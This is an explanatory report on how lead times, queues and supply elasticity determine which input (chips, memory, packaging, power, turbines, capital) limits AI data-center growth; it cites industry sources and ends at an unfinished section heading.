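# Lead times and supply elasticity of the inputs to AI scaling

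## Lead time, supply elasticity and the inputs to AI computing

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, buildings that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. To add computing capacity they need money, a building, advanced processors, memory and electricity, and a shortage of any one delays the rest. Suppliers can expand some of these inputs within months and others only over many years. Two measures describe the difference. *Lead time* is the time from a credible commitment to buy or build something until it is usable. *Supply elasticity* is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied, within a stated period, for each one percent rise in price.

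Lead times and supply elasticity both matter for forecasting AI growth because the input in shortest supply changes over time. According to the research institute Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the tightest part of the AI chip supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025 was packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Later in 2025 it was the memory itself. A common argument is that shortages last longest where supply is slow to expand, so lead times are a better guide than current scarcity to which input will limit AI computing in 2028 or 2030. This is plausible but hard to test, because published lead times start and stop at different points and often combine quite different kinds of waiting.

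### One gigawatt, from the decision to the first job

The industry sizes data centers by electric power. *IT capacity* is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Epoch AI's cost model of a typical American facility multiplies IT power by 1.14 to cover this overhead, so a site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of IT capacity draws about 1.14 GW when every server runs at full load. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

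Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost of a data center at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. Buyers spend much of the money years before any chip runs. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a big part of Google's $180 billion capital budget was going into deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, and another part into data-center construction for 2027.

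The building shelters, powers and cools the servers, which contain *AI accelerators*, chip packages built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs. Each accelerator combines three inputs from the semiconductor industry. The chips that do the calculating come from processor wafers, discs of silicon on which a factory called a *fab* prints circuits. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, holds the data and feeds it to the processor at high speed. *Advanced packaging* joins the two on one dense wiring layer; the main version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin generation requires about 55,000 processor wafers of the most advanced type in use (3 nanometer), 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 memory wafers. Printing the finest layers on these wafers would occupy about three and a half *EUV machines* for a year. Only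 the Dutch company ASML makes these extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools. Together the machines cost about $1.2 billion, far less than the data center they make possible, which is one reason not to rely on an input's price to judge its importance.

Supplying electricity takes two more inputs, a power plant to generate it and a grid connection (transmission lines, substations, transformers) to carry it to the site and lower the voltage. Some developers put generators on their own side of the utility meter. This *behind-the-meter power* can replace part or all of the grid connection.

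Much of this work runs in parallel, but the operator can't start a first job, whether a training run or answering users' requests, until everything is in place. In its data on construction times, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power is still missing by then, it assumes a later date. The *binding input* is the one whose shortage limits how much AI computing capacity can start running at a given date.

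### When the clock starts and stops

The lead time for a building or a factory has six stages. First, the buyer commits by signing a contract or approving a budget that suppliers find credible. Authorities then grant permits, and the builder orders equipment, starting with the items that take longest to deliver. The fourth stage is construction, and the fifth is testing, in which engineers run the plant and fix what fails. The last stage is the *ramp*, in which a new plant goes from first output to full volume and normal yield (the share of units that work).

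In practice the stages overlap. Buyers put down deposits on turbines well before they need them, and a developer can apply for permits before the funding is in place, as Epoch AI notes in an essay on lead times and the growth of computing. Adding up the stages end to end therefore overstates the lead time, while leaving out the early ones understates it, sometimes by a lot. In the same essay, Epoch AI reports a construction time of about three years for TSMC's plant in Arizona, but allows four to five years for a new cutting-edge fab when permits and other preliminaries are included.

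The start and end of a lead time are both hard to define. Epoch AI starts a fab's lead time when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it, which it admits is "fairly vague". It ends the lead time somewhere between the first chips, most of which may be faulty, and production at full capacity. For data centers it has firmer evidence, and counts from the first land clearing or construction work that appears in satellite images or permits. This leaves out any time the developer has already spent securing land and power. Companies also disagree about when a data center becomes "operational". Some give the date the site begins to draw power, and others the date its computing clusters first come online.

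Large sites also open in phases. Epoch AI forecast a first phase in March 2026 for Microsoft's Fairwater data center and full operation in September 2027, so two correct lead times for the same project could differ by eighteen months. Epoch AI's figures for gigawatt-scale sites range from just over a year to about 3.6 years in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). That spread must partly reflect real differences in speed, but it will also reflect different definitions of lead time.

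### Making, waiting and expanding

Even with clear end points, a quoted lead time can mean any of three things. *Production time* is how long one unit takes to make and deliver when no orders are ahead of it. *Queue time* is how long a new order waits behind earlier ones. *Expansion time* is how long it takes to add production capacity, from the decision until full output. A utility buying one turbine has to wait for the queue time plus the production time. Estimating how much AI computing the world can add by 2030 also requires knowing the expansion time.

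The arithmetic of queues rests on a theorem, which Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, write as

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) the average rate at which they arrive, and W the average time each one spends there. Knowing any two gives the other. Their example of a chip factory starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 unfinished wafers on the floor at a typical moment, so a wafer takes 45,000 ÷ 1,000 = 45 days to pass through. Nobody has to follow an individual wafer to find this out.

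The same division works for an order book, with the backlog as L and yearly output as the rate. If a turbine maker has 100 GW of orders and builds 20 GW a year, a customer who orders today waits 100 ÷ 20 = 5 years, even though each machine takes far less time to make.

GE Vernova, an American turbine maker, is close to this case. By July 2026 it had 116 GW of orders and slot reservations (places in the production schedule that customers hold ahead of a firm order) and could produce 20 GW a year, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). The backlog equals 5.8 years of production at that rate. The company plans to reach 30 GW a year by 2030. If output rose steadily to that level, it would clear the backlog in about four and a half years, which fits the 2031 delivery dates it was selling at the time.

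Little's law requires a reasonably steady system. Little and Graves ask that the amount of unfinished work be about the same at the start and end of the period, but GE Vernova signed 20 GW in a quarter in which it shipped 3 GW. With a backlog growing that fast, the estimated wait depends heavily on which rate is used. Dividing 116 GW by the arrival rate of 80 GW a year gives a wait of under eighteen months, which is far too short for the customer at the back. Dividing by output gives the time needed to clear the orders ahead, so it is the better measure when the supplier serves orders in sequence. The result is still an estimate, and some reservations may never become orders, which would shorten the wait. The wait could also be much longer, since 3 GW a quarter is only 12 GW a year, and at that pace the queue would last almost ten years. One quarter's shipments are weak evidence, but the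 output figure needs as much checking as the backlog.

Quoted lead times lengthen when demand rises because they include time spent in the queue. GE Vernova (2025) reported that its gas turbine backlog, including reservations, grew from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025. The backlog was 83 GW in the company's next results and 116 GW by mid-2026. At a constant output of 20 GW a year, the queue time rose from 2.75 to 5.8 years in the twelve months to mid-2026. A customer who ordered a turbine at the end of that period instead of the start would receive it about four years later, even if turbines took no longer to build. Widespread cancellations would shorten the quoted wait without any new factories.

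Expansion time differs because it starts only when a supplier decides to expand. In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification yet for going beyond 20 GW a year, even though customers were already queuing, Utility Dive reported. The 30 GW plan came later, and in July 2026 an analyst at BNP Paribas said "the jury's out" on it.

Buyers do not always have to wait for either. The *effective lead time* is the lead time of the fastest route that meets the need, including substitutes and supply taken from other users. Taking supply by outbidding other users, without adding capacity, is called *reallocation*, and its potential depends on how much of the input those users still consume. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge processor wafers for AI chips in 2024 and 2025, so they could take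 wafers from makers of phones and PCs. The same four companies already consumed nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025, so there was almost no one left to outbid. Patel thinks most of the wafers available for reallocation are gone too, now that Nvidia has become TSMC's biggest customer. Switching suppliers can also help, but not much with turbines at present, because Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW and Mitsubishi has one of 35 GW (Jaffe, 2026).

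### How supply responds to price

For a period of length T, supply elasticity is

E(T) = (percentage change in quantity supplied within T) ÷ (percentage change in price)

Suppose the makers of a component sell 100 units a year, and its price rises by 40 percent and stays there. After one year they supply 104 units, an elasticity of 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1. After four years, with new factories running, they supply 160, an elasticity of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. Because the result depends so much on the time allowed, an elasticity is close to meaningless without a stated period. If the one-year elasticity stays at 0.1, buyers who want 20 percent more of the component within the first year have to bid the price up by 200 percent.

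A shortage can lengthen lead times instead of raising prices. Memory makers have raised their prices steeply, but Patel observes that TSMC has not, and that ASML has never raised the price of a machine by more than its capabilities improved. When a supplier holds its price down, customers queue, so an elasticity calculated from list prices will be misleading.

The explanation for why supply becomes more elastic over time goes back to Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), which uses fish as an example. On any one day, the weather determines the catch, and the price rations it. If a cattle disease makes meat expensive and unsafe for a year or two, higher fish prices keep sailors in the fishing ports and bring old boats back into use, including some not built for fishing. The catch grows, but each fish costs more to catch. If people permanently lose their taste for meat, there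 is time to build new boats and train new crews, and the price of fish may even end up lower than before, provided the sea holds enough fish.

Marshall distinguished four time periods for analyzing supply. In the shortest, supply is the stock on hand. Over months or a year, it is what existing plants can produce running full time and overtime, and each extra unit costs more. Over several years, it is what new plants can produce. Across generations, knowledge, population and capital also change.

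AI computing has close counterparts to these classes. Patel has seen AI labs pay up to $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, on two- to three-year contracts. The chip costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. The contract price is for stock on hand, which is the first class. Running existing fabs harder, or moving their output from phones to AI, belongs to the second class, and building new fabs belongs to the third.

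Lead time therefore depends on how much a buyer wants. Suppliers can fill small orders from stock and larger ones with spare capacity, but the largest orders have to wait for new plants. Epoch AI's essay estimates practically no wait for renting up to $30 million of computing, half a year for buying up to $1 billion of GPUs, and four to five years at around $300 billion, where existing fabs no longer suffice. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year, though the figure could be as low as four months.

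Two of Marshall's footnotes are relevant to AI. In one, he says that printers could not increase the number of skilled typesetters nearly as fast as the supply of type and presses. So each of an industry's inputs has its own "long period", and so do the inputs to those inputs. In the other, he discusses the economist Thomas Tooke's history of saltpetre, hemp and iron in wartime. Their prices jumped when military demand rose, and drifted down whenever it stopped growing fast. Marshall concluded that demand that keeps climbing can keep a price high for several years, even for a good that would get cheaper if demand grew more steadily. AI demand has kept climbing so far, with the four big designers spending $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025.

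### Delay and pace

A single lead-time figure leaves out something that elasticity over several periods would reveal, namely how fast supply grows once it starts growing. Call the initial wait D and the yearly growth rate after it g. Output then stays at its starting level Q₀ until year D, and afterwards follows

Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + g)^(t − D)

If the supply of one input grows 10 percent a year after a one-year delay, and the supply of another grows 40 percent a year after a three-year delay, the first is ahead at the end of year three, but the second overtakes it during year four. By the end of year five, the first has reached 1.46 times its starting level and the second 1.96 times, so ranking them by lead time alone would misidentify the bottleneck in that year.

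The supply of some inputs starts to grow after a short delay but then grows slowly. By Patel's figures, ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year and will make 80 next year and slightly more than 100 by the end of the decade, which is growth of roughly 10 percent a year. GE Vernova plans to raise turbine production from 20 to 30 GW a year by 2030, or about 11 percent a year. For durable equipment, the installed stock matters as well as yearly output. EUV machines stay in use for a decade or more, so Patel expects the 250 to 300 now installed to become about 700 by 2030. Fabs could then print far more chips each year, even though ASML's yearly output would have grown by less than half.

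### The ranges in common use

The figures in the table circulate widely in discussions of AI growth, but they still need testing, and they do not all measure the same kind of lead time. Estimates differ most for power plants. Santiago Gallino, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, allows most of a decade to permit, build and commission one. Epoch AI estimates two to three years, the low end of a historical range of two to six years for construction, because it expects AI money to clear some of the obstacles. Its estimate is therefore more a forecast than a record of past construction times. The packaging range also looks doubtful, because TSMC's expansion eased the packaging shortage during 2025, within about a year of its worst point, although TSMC must have decided to expand earlier.

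| Input | Commonly quoted lead time | Kind of lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Months | Time to raise or redirect funds | Rule of thumb |
| AI accelerators from existing output | About 6 months | Production plus queue | Epoch AI |
| Data-center building | 1–2 years; up to 3.6 at gigawatt scale | Production (construction) | Epoch AI, GlobeSt |
| Advanced packaging and memory | 2–4 years | Expansion | Rule of thumb |
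| New fab | 3–5 years | Expansion | Rule of thumb; Epoch AI has 4–5 |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years | Production plus queue | Gallino |
| Heavy gas turbine | 4–5 years | Mostly queue | Utility Dive |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years, or most of a decade | Expansion, with or without permits | Epoch AI, Gallino |
| Transmission line | Longer than a fab | Expansion, including years of permits | Rule of thumb |

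## How unequal lead times determine the next shortage

A factory's output this year depends on what its owner expected several years ago. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel describes how Google's managers realized in late 2025 that they needed far more AI chips and asked TSMC for wafers. TSMC had already sold almost everything it could make in 2026, so it offered perhaps 5 to 10 percent more and began planning for 2027. Nvidia had committed earlier and got most of the supply. Patel inferred this account from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong, but the same problem arises wherever lead times are long. Gallino argues that in such cases the decisive move comes years before anyone places an order.

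Suppose AI demand grows faster than any supplier expected. Suppliers who can expand in six months soon catch up. Those who need four years keep delivering what they planned four years earlier, and the gap between supply and demand widens until their new plants open.

### The shortfall formula

Let the need for an input grow by a factor G each year, while its suppliers planned for growth by a factor F. Let L be the expansion time in years. If capacity matched need when the suppliers made their plans, then L years later need has grown G^L times and capacity F^L times, so

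shortfall = need ÷ capacity = (G/F)^L

A shortfall of 2 means buyers want twice as much as suppliers can make. The formula gives the largest shortfall, which occurs just before the first plants ordered in response to the boom reach full output.

The table uses G = 2.5, which is close to Epoch AI's finding that spending on AI chip components rose 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025. F = 1.5 would be an ambitious plan in most heavy industries.

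| Expansion time | Growth in need | Growth in capacity if F = 1.5 | Shortfall if F = 1.5 | Shortfall if F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 2.3 times | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 15.6 times | 3.4 times | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 39.1 times | 5.1 times | 7.7 | 2.4 |

Suppliers in the F = 1.5 column all underestimate yearly growth by the same factor, but the error compounds, so doubling the expansion time squares the shortfall. The last column shows that the shortfall also depends on the forecast. A supplier with a four-year expansion time who planned for a doubling every year ends up less short (2.4) than a two-year supplier who planned for 1.5-fold yearly growth (2.8). To do as well as the one-year supplier in the F = 1.5 column, the four-year supplier would have to plan for about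 2.2-fold yearly growth. The argument therefore holds only if suppliers with long lead times do not forecast much better than everyone else.

Many quoted lead times include time spent waiting in a queue, so they do not belong in this formula. The four to five years quoted for a heavy gas turbine, for example, are mostly queue time. The queue results from an earlier shortfall, so using the quoted figure as L would count the same shortage twice.

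A shortfall of 7.7 means that buyers would want 7.7 times the available capacity at the old price. Demand would fall as the price rose. If every 1 percent rise in price reduced demand by 1 percent, the gap would close once the price reached 7.7 times its old level.

### How the binding input changes

AI computing needs its inputs in roughly fixed proportions, so the binding input is whichever one covers the smallest share of its need.

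Suppose input A covers 60 percent of the need today and has a one-year expansion time. Input B covers 150 percent and has a four-year expansion time. The need grows 2.5 times a year, and the capacity already under construction for both inputs grows 1.5 times a year. Each input's coverage then shrinks every year to 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6 of what it was, until new plants open. B's coverage after t years is

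1.5 × 0.6^t

which reaches 100 percent after about 0.8 years. Suppose also that suppliers of both inputs recognize the true growth rate today and order enough new capacity to catch up.

| Time from today | A covers | B covers | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 150% | A |
| Year 1, before A's new plants open | 36% | 90% | A |
| Year 1, after they open | 100% | 90% | B |
| Year 2 | 100% | 54% | B |
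| Year 3 | 100% | 32% | B |
| Year 4, before B's new plants open | 100% | 19% | B |

B seems to be in surplus today, but it is the binding input for the three years after A catches up. Only orders placed today would end that shortage by year four, and anyone who looked only at today's scarcity would put all their money into A instead.

In year two, A's suppliers can make all the A that is needed, but their customers can use only 54 percent of it because there is not enough B. Half of the suppliers' new plant stands idle during a boom. If they respond by building only for the orders they receive, A may be short again when B's new plants open.

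Patel's account of recent years follows the same pattern. Packaging, power and data centers have each been the bottleneck, but all of them were quicker to expand than the chip supply chain, and Patel expects the shortage to return there. The shift from packaging to memory in 2025 partly fits the pattern. Packaging recovered quickly, while Epoch AI reports that the memory shortage should continue through 2027.

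Lead times were only part of the cause. New accelerator designs also made the need for memory grow faster than the need for packaging. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than double the H200's 141 gigabytes. When G differs between inputs, the bottleneck can move even if their lead times are identical.

### Conditions under which the argument fails

The formula assumes that capacity equals need at the start. If suppliers instead start with S times the capacity buyers need, the shortfall after L years is (G/F)^L ÷ S. B's 50 percent surplus lasted less than ten months, and even a 100 percent surplus would have lasted only about sixteen. To avoid a shortage for all four years, B's suppliers would have to start with 7.7 times the capacity that buyers need today.

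According to *Capacity Expansion for Random Exponential Demand Growth with Lead Times*, a supplier can avoid a shortage by starting each expansion when demand reaches a fixed proportion of the capacity that is installed or on order. If growth were certain, that proportion would be 1 ÷ G^L, where G is the annual growth factor and L is the expansion time in years. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, a supplier that takes one year to expand should start when demand reaches 40 percent of that capacity, and one that takes four years should start at 2.6 percent. A four-year supplier that expected demand to grow only 1.5-fold a year would wait until 20 percent.

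Uncertainty is a reason to start even earlier. According to Ryan's *Capacity expansion with lead times and autocorrelated random demand*, so is momentum, the tendency of growth in one period to carry over into the next, and planners who overlook it or misjudge its strength can make substantial errors. Even so, few companies could justify a new factory to their shareholders when the existing ones are 97 percent empty.

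Suppliers can also overestimate growth. If they plan for need to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and it grows by only 1.5, the ratios in the table invert, and after four years capacity is 7.7 times the need. The input with the longest lead time then has the worst glut. If demand falls outright, it becomes the only constraint. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares AI data centers to the fiber-optic networks that telecom companies overbuilt in the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful but were badly financed and timed. Suppliers who remember such gluts have a reason to keep F low.

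A more serious weakness is the assumption that an input catches up as soon as its new plants open. In the example, A's suppliers have to multiply their output by 2.8 at the end of year one. If they can only double it each year from then on, need grows faster than supply, so A's coverage keeps falling and A remains the binding input for all four years, even though its lead time is only a quarter as long as B's. If they can triple output each year, the switch to B comes after 2.3 years instead of one.

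Suppliers may not want to catch up with demand. *AI for AI* (2026), a study of investment in electricity supply for data centers, notes that every new power plant lowers the price that existing plants receive. An owner of several plants weighs the profit from another plant against the loss on the existing ones, and the best choice can be to stop building while demand is still growing. High prices may therefore fail to bring enough new supply in time, particularly when construction is slow, costly and irreversible.

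Even without delays, the bottleneck can move from one input to another because inputs grow at different rates. In a simplified model from a Stanford course, each input grows at a steady rate. Energy becomes the bottleneck when chip production grows by more than 80 percent a year, and memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck when energy growth rises to 50 percent. A series of different shortages is therefore weak evidence that lead times are responsible. The duration of each shortage is more informative. After suppliers decide to respond, a shortage caused by lead times should last roughly as long as it takes them to expand capacity, whereas a shortage caused by slow growth can continue indefinitely.

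Stockpiling also changes when shortages occur. During the first year of the example, A's shortage leaves much of B's output unused. If B can be stored and buyers keep all the unused output, by the end of the year they hold about 1.1 times their initial annual need. That would delay B's shortage from year one until just before year two. Memory chips can be stored long enough for this, but electricity is much harder to store. Hoarding also makes forecasting harder, because suppliers can't easily tell whether buyers are ordering out of fear or need.

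### Effective lead time

The formula also treats every input as irreplaceable. Where buyers have a faster route, L should be the effective lead time.

At the growth rates used above, an input with a ten-year lead time would have a shortfall of 165, far worse than anything in the table. But if a substitute takes two years, the effective lead time is two years and the shortfall is 2.8. An input with a three-year lead time and no substitute has a shortfall of 4.6, so it binds first.

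*From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives a lead time of ten years, from planning to grid connection, for new data-center projects in Amsterdam and Tokyo. A company that needs its computers in Amsterdam has to wait, but one training a model can usually build somewhere else. New transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026), while developers can build very large data centers in one to two. Yet the same paper cites an estimate that grid constraints could delay only about 20 percent of the data-center capacity planned worldwide for 2030. Most projects evidently do not depend on a new line, because they can use spare capacity on the existing grid or, in some cases, generate their own power.

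This explains much of the disagreement between Gallino and Patel. Gallino calls transformers, turbines and transmission lines the binding constraint on AI, and they do have very long lead times. Patel says that chipmaking has the longest lead times, which seems inconsistent with the figures for transmission lines unless one compares the fastest available ways to add power and chips. Data centers can get power in many ways, but there is no substitute for ASML's lithography machines. The disagreement about the coming years therefore depends mainly on how much power the substitutes can supply, and how soon.

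Buyers pay heavily for speed because idle time is expensive. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the value of earlier computing the "speed premium" and uses the rental price of an Nvidia H100, $2.40 an hour, as its lower bound. At that price, a site with 100,000 H100s that opens a year late forgoes about $2.1 billion in rent, so a faster source of power can easily be worth a higher price.

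However, substitutes have their own lead times and limits. *AI for AI* puts the wait for a new gas turbine at five to seven years, so a developer who orders large turbines to avoid the grid queue may join another queue. If a substitute with a two-year lead time can cover only a third of the missing supply, the effective lead time is two years for that third and much longer for the rest. The queue for the substitute also grows as more buyers switch to it.

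Reallocating supply from other uses to AI also has a limit. If AI started with 11 percent of leading-edge wafers, and its use of them grew 2.5-fold each year while total output stayed flat, it would need all of them within about two and a half years.

Reallocation can sustain a single company's growth for longer than the industry's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a major AI company can keep growing in the near term by acquiring a larger share of existing chips. The report cites an estimate that one company might own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-center AI chips at any time. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range would quadruple a company's computing power without any new fabs, but would leave its competitors with fewer chips.

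### What the economics of time to build adds

Economists call the delay between starting an investment and using it *time to build*. The standard reference, Kydland and Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), uses this delay to explain booms and recessions. It modifies a standard model of economic growth so that new capital takes several periods to complete, and fits the model to postwar quarterly American data. In the model, today's capacity reflects decisions made about a year ago, as in the shortfall formula.

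But firms in their model make the best forecasts they can from what they know, so their errors don't run in the same direction year after year. A shortfall of (G/F)^L arises only if growth exceeds the plan in every year of the lead time. Time to build alone produces gluts as readily as shortages after a surprise. Predicting that AI's slowest inputs will be short requires separate evidence that their suppliers keep underestimating demand.

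The Kydland and Prescott model has also had mixed success in fitting data. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) estimated a very similar model and got results that conflicted with Kydland and Prescott's. The estimated model also left much of the variation in investment in buildings and equipment unexplained.

Later work comes closer to the AI case by allowing different inputs to have different delays. In *The Bullwhip* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a supplier whose output takes three periods to reach the final producer has to commit three periods ahead, so it responds to the demand it expects by then. Distant suppliers respond less than those close to the customer when a jump in demand is likely to fade, but more when it signals that demand will rise further. Leng and colleagues attribute about 75 percent of supply-chain volatility in American manufacturing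 to shocks with this kind of momentum.

This is a real challenge to the lead-time argument. AI demand has had strong momentum, so suppliers with the longest lead times ought to be expanding the most and should have the highest F. A partial answer comes from a version of the model in which firms can't tell a passing shock from one that will build, and have to judge from past sales alone. Their forecasts give some weight to each possibility, so in a boom that keeps building they would be too low at first but should improve as the evidence comes in. That points to a severe shortage early in a boom and smaller ones later, instead of a constant F.

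Delays also add up along a supply chain, as *Echoes and Delays* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) emphasizes. If a fab takes three years, but the maker of its machines first needs two years to expand, the total delay can reach five years, and the shortfall rises from 4.6 to 12.9. The paper also finds that the worst bottlenecks are sectors that buy from and sell to many important parts of the economy, where even a small extra delay spreads widely, and not simply the sectors with the longest production times. By that standard, lithography machines matter a great deal, since makers of both processors and memory depend on them.

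L can change over time. Meier (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, Time to Build, and the Business Cycle*, divided the order backlogs of American equipment makers by their monthly sales and found waits of between three and ten months since 1968. Surprisingly, the waits were longest in recessions, which Meier attributes to disruptions in the supply of parts. Earlier research found the opposite pattern between 1946 and 1959, possibly because of military orders for the Korean War, and the AI boom looks more like that period. Waits can therefore lengthen because of too many orders or too few parts, and the backlog figure alone is not enough to tell which.

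Companies can also pay to shorten the delay. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) note that the US government sped up construction of the Pentagon during the Second World War by having crews work around the clock, and that the cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million. They study thousands of construction projects in India, which took a median of 2.5 years to build. After a squeeze on bank lending began in 2015, the more affected firms started fewer new projects but finished existing ones faster, especially those near completion. A credit squeeze is almost the reverse of the AI boom, but both give firms a strong reason to want results sooner. A buyer should therefore be able to speed up a half-built data center more easily than a fab that hasn't been started.

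In the Indian data, projects took 0.18 percent longer for each 1 percent increase in size. A project ten times as large would therefore take about one and a half times as long, adding about 1.3 years to the median. This is close to Epoch AI's guess that each tenfold increase in spending on computing adds about a year, though that guess covers the wait for a whole order rather than a single building.

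## Capital: how fast money can be committed

Lists of lead times usually rank capital as the fastest input, at a few months, because a large cloud company can add $20 billion to its AI budget much sooner than anyone could build another power plant. This is about right for companies that have the cash or can easily borrow it. Some other buyers have waited longer, and even the richest pay for much of their equipment well before they can use it.

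### Where the money comes from

The largest source of capital is the cash that big technology companies earn from their existing businesses. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The four expect to spend more than $720 billion in the whole of 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

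| Company | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 forecast made in January | 2026 forecast made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

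For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

The four companies can fund little more spending from their own cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for all except Microsoft. A trillion-dollar budget would exceed this year's by about $270 billion, more than four times their free cash flow, so unless earnings grow very quickly, investors would have to supply much of the increase.

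Alphabet already relies on outside investors. In the third quarter, its operations brought in $42.3 billion, $9.1 billion less than its capital expenditure. According to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter. Together, these sales raised four and a half times the shortfall.

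A company can also rent a data center that someone else builds. Meta is paying 20 percent of the cost of two such projects and will start renting the finished sites in Texas in 2028 and Louisiana in 2029. Fitzgerald puts the total cost at $41 billion, so other investors have to provide about $33 billion. Some of the money for projects like these comes from bonds, and some from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly instead of through banks or public markets.

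The lease on the Louisiana site, Hyperion, initially runs four years, and Meta can extend it to as many as twenty. Meta counts about $12.3 billion as its initial commitment. It has also promised to make up bondholders' losses if it leaves before the twenty years are over, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. Meta considers that payment unlikely and records no liability for it.

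Buyers of chips, servers and electricity usually commit money through purchase commitments, which are signed promises to pay for something the supplier has yet to deliver. These commitments stay off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery, and *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that the big buyers don't all count them the same way. Buyers also pay some suppliers in advance, for instance to reserve turbines or to help fund new memory production lines.

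These promises now far exceed a year's spending. The Wall Street Journal found that nine companies, including cloud companies and chip designers such as Nvidia, had $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments and $1.2 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, together about five times their capital expenditure over the previous year. By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle alone had promised more than $3 trillion, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). These totals are a poor guide to spending in any single year. Just under half of Meta's $800 billion, for example, is for data-center leases that have not started, with payments spread over as long as 30 years.

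### Why spending runs ahead of capacity

In Patel's March 2026 interview, the host said the four companies' capital expenditure, then forecast at $600 billion, would pay for close to 50 GW at yearly rental prices. The host asked why they would open so much less capacity that year.

That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the cost of buying computers against one year's rent. At a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion buys about 14 GW. This is the same order of magnitude as the roughly 20 GW that Patel expected all builders together to add in the United States in 2026.

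Companies still pay for some capacity before the year they add it. Patel says this year's budgets include deposits on turbines, work on future buildings, and down payments on electricity contracts. Similarly, companies paid for part of 2026's new capacity in 2025. If they built the same amount every year, these early payments would cancel out. When they build more each year, they pay more in advance for next year's projects than they paid last year for this year's.

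A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose companies pay a share *a* of each project's cost *k* years early, and the cost of the capacity they open grows by a factor G each year. Then

spending ÷ cost of the capacity opening this year = 1 + a(G^k − 1)

In the third quarter, data centers made up about 35 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, and servers and networking equipment made up the rest. If data centers account for the same share of the cost of new capacity (a = 0.35), capacity doubles every year and companies pay for buildings one year early, spending is 35 percent higher than the cost of what opens that year. If they pay two years early, spending is about twice that cost. Longer lead times for buildings and power therefore raise this year's spending without adding to this year's computing. The excess would disappear if growth stopped.

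The timing of investment is hard to infer from company accounts, including Microsoft's. About three quarters of its capital expenditure in the third quarter went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from half a year earlier. 财联社 (2026), in *微软，业绩全面超预期*, interprets this as a preference for equipment that earns revenue quickly, but the share would also rise if Microsoft were filling buildings it had paid for earlier. 陆 (2026) notes in *微软最新财报出炉* that the figure includes higher prices for memory and storage, so some of the increase bought no extra computing.

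### Is "months" right?

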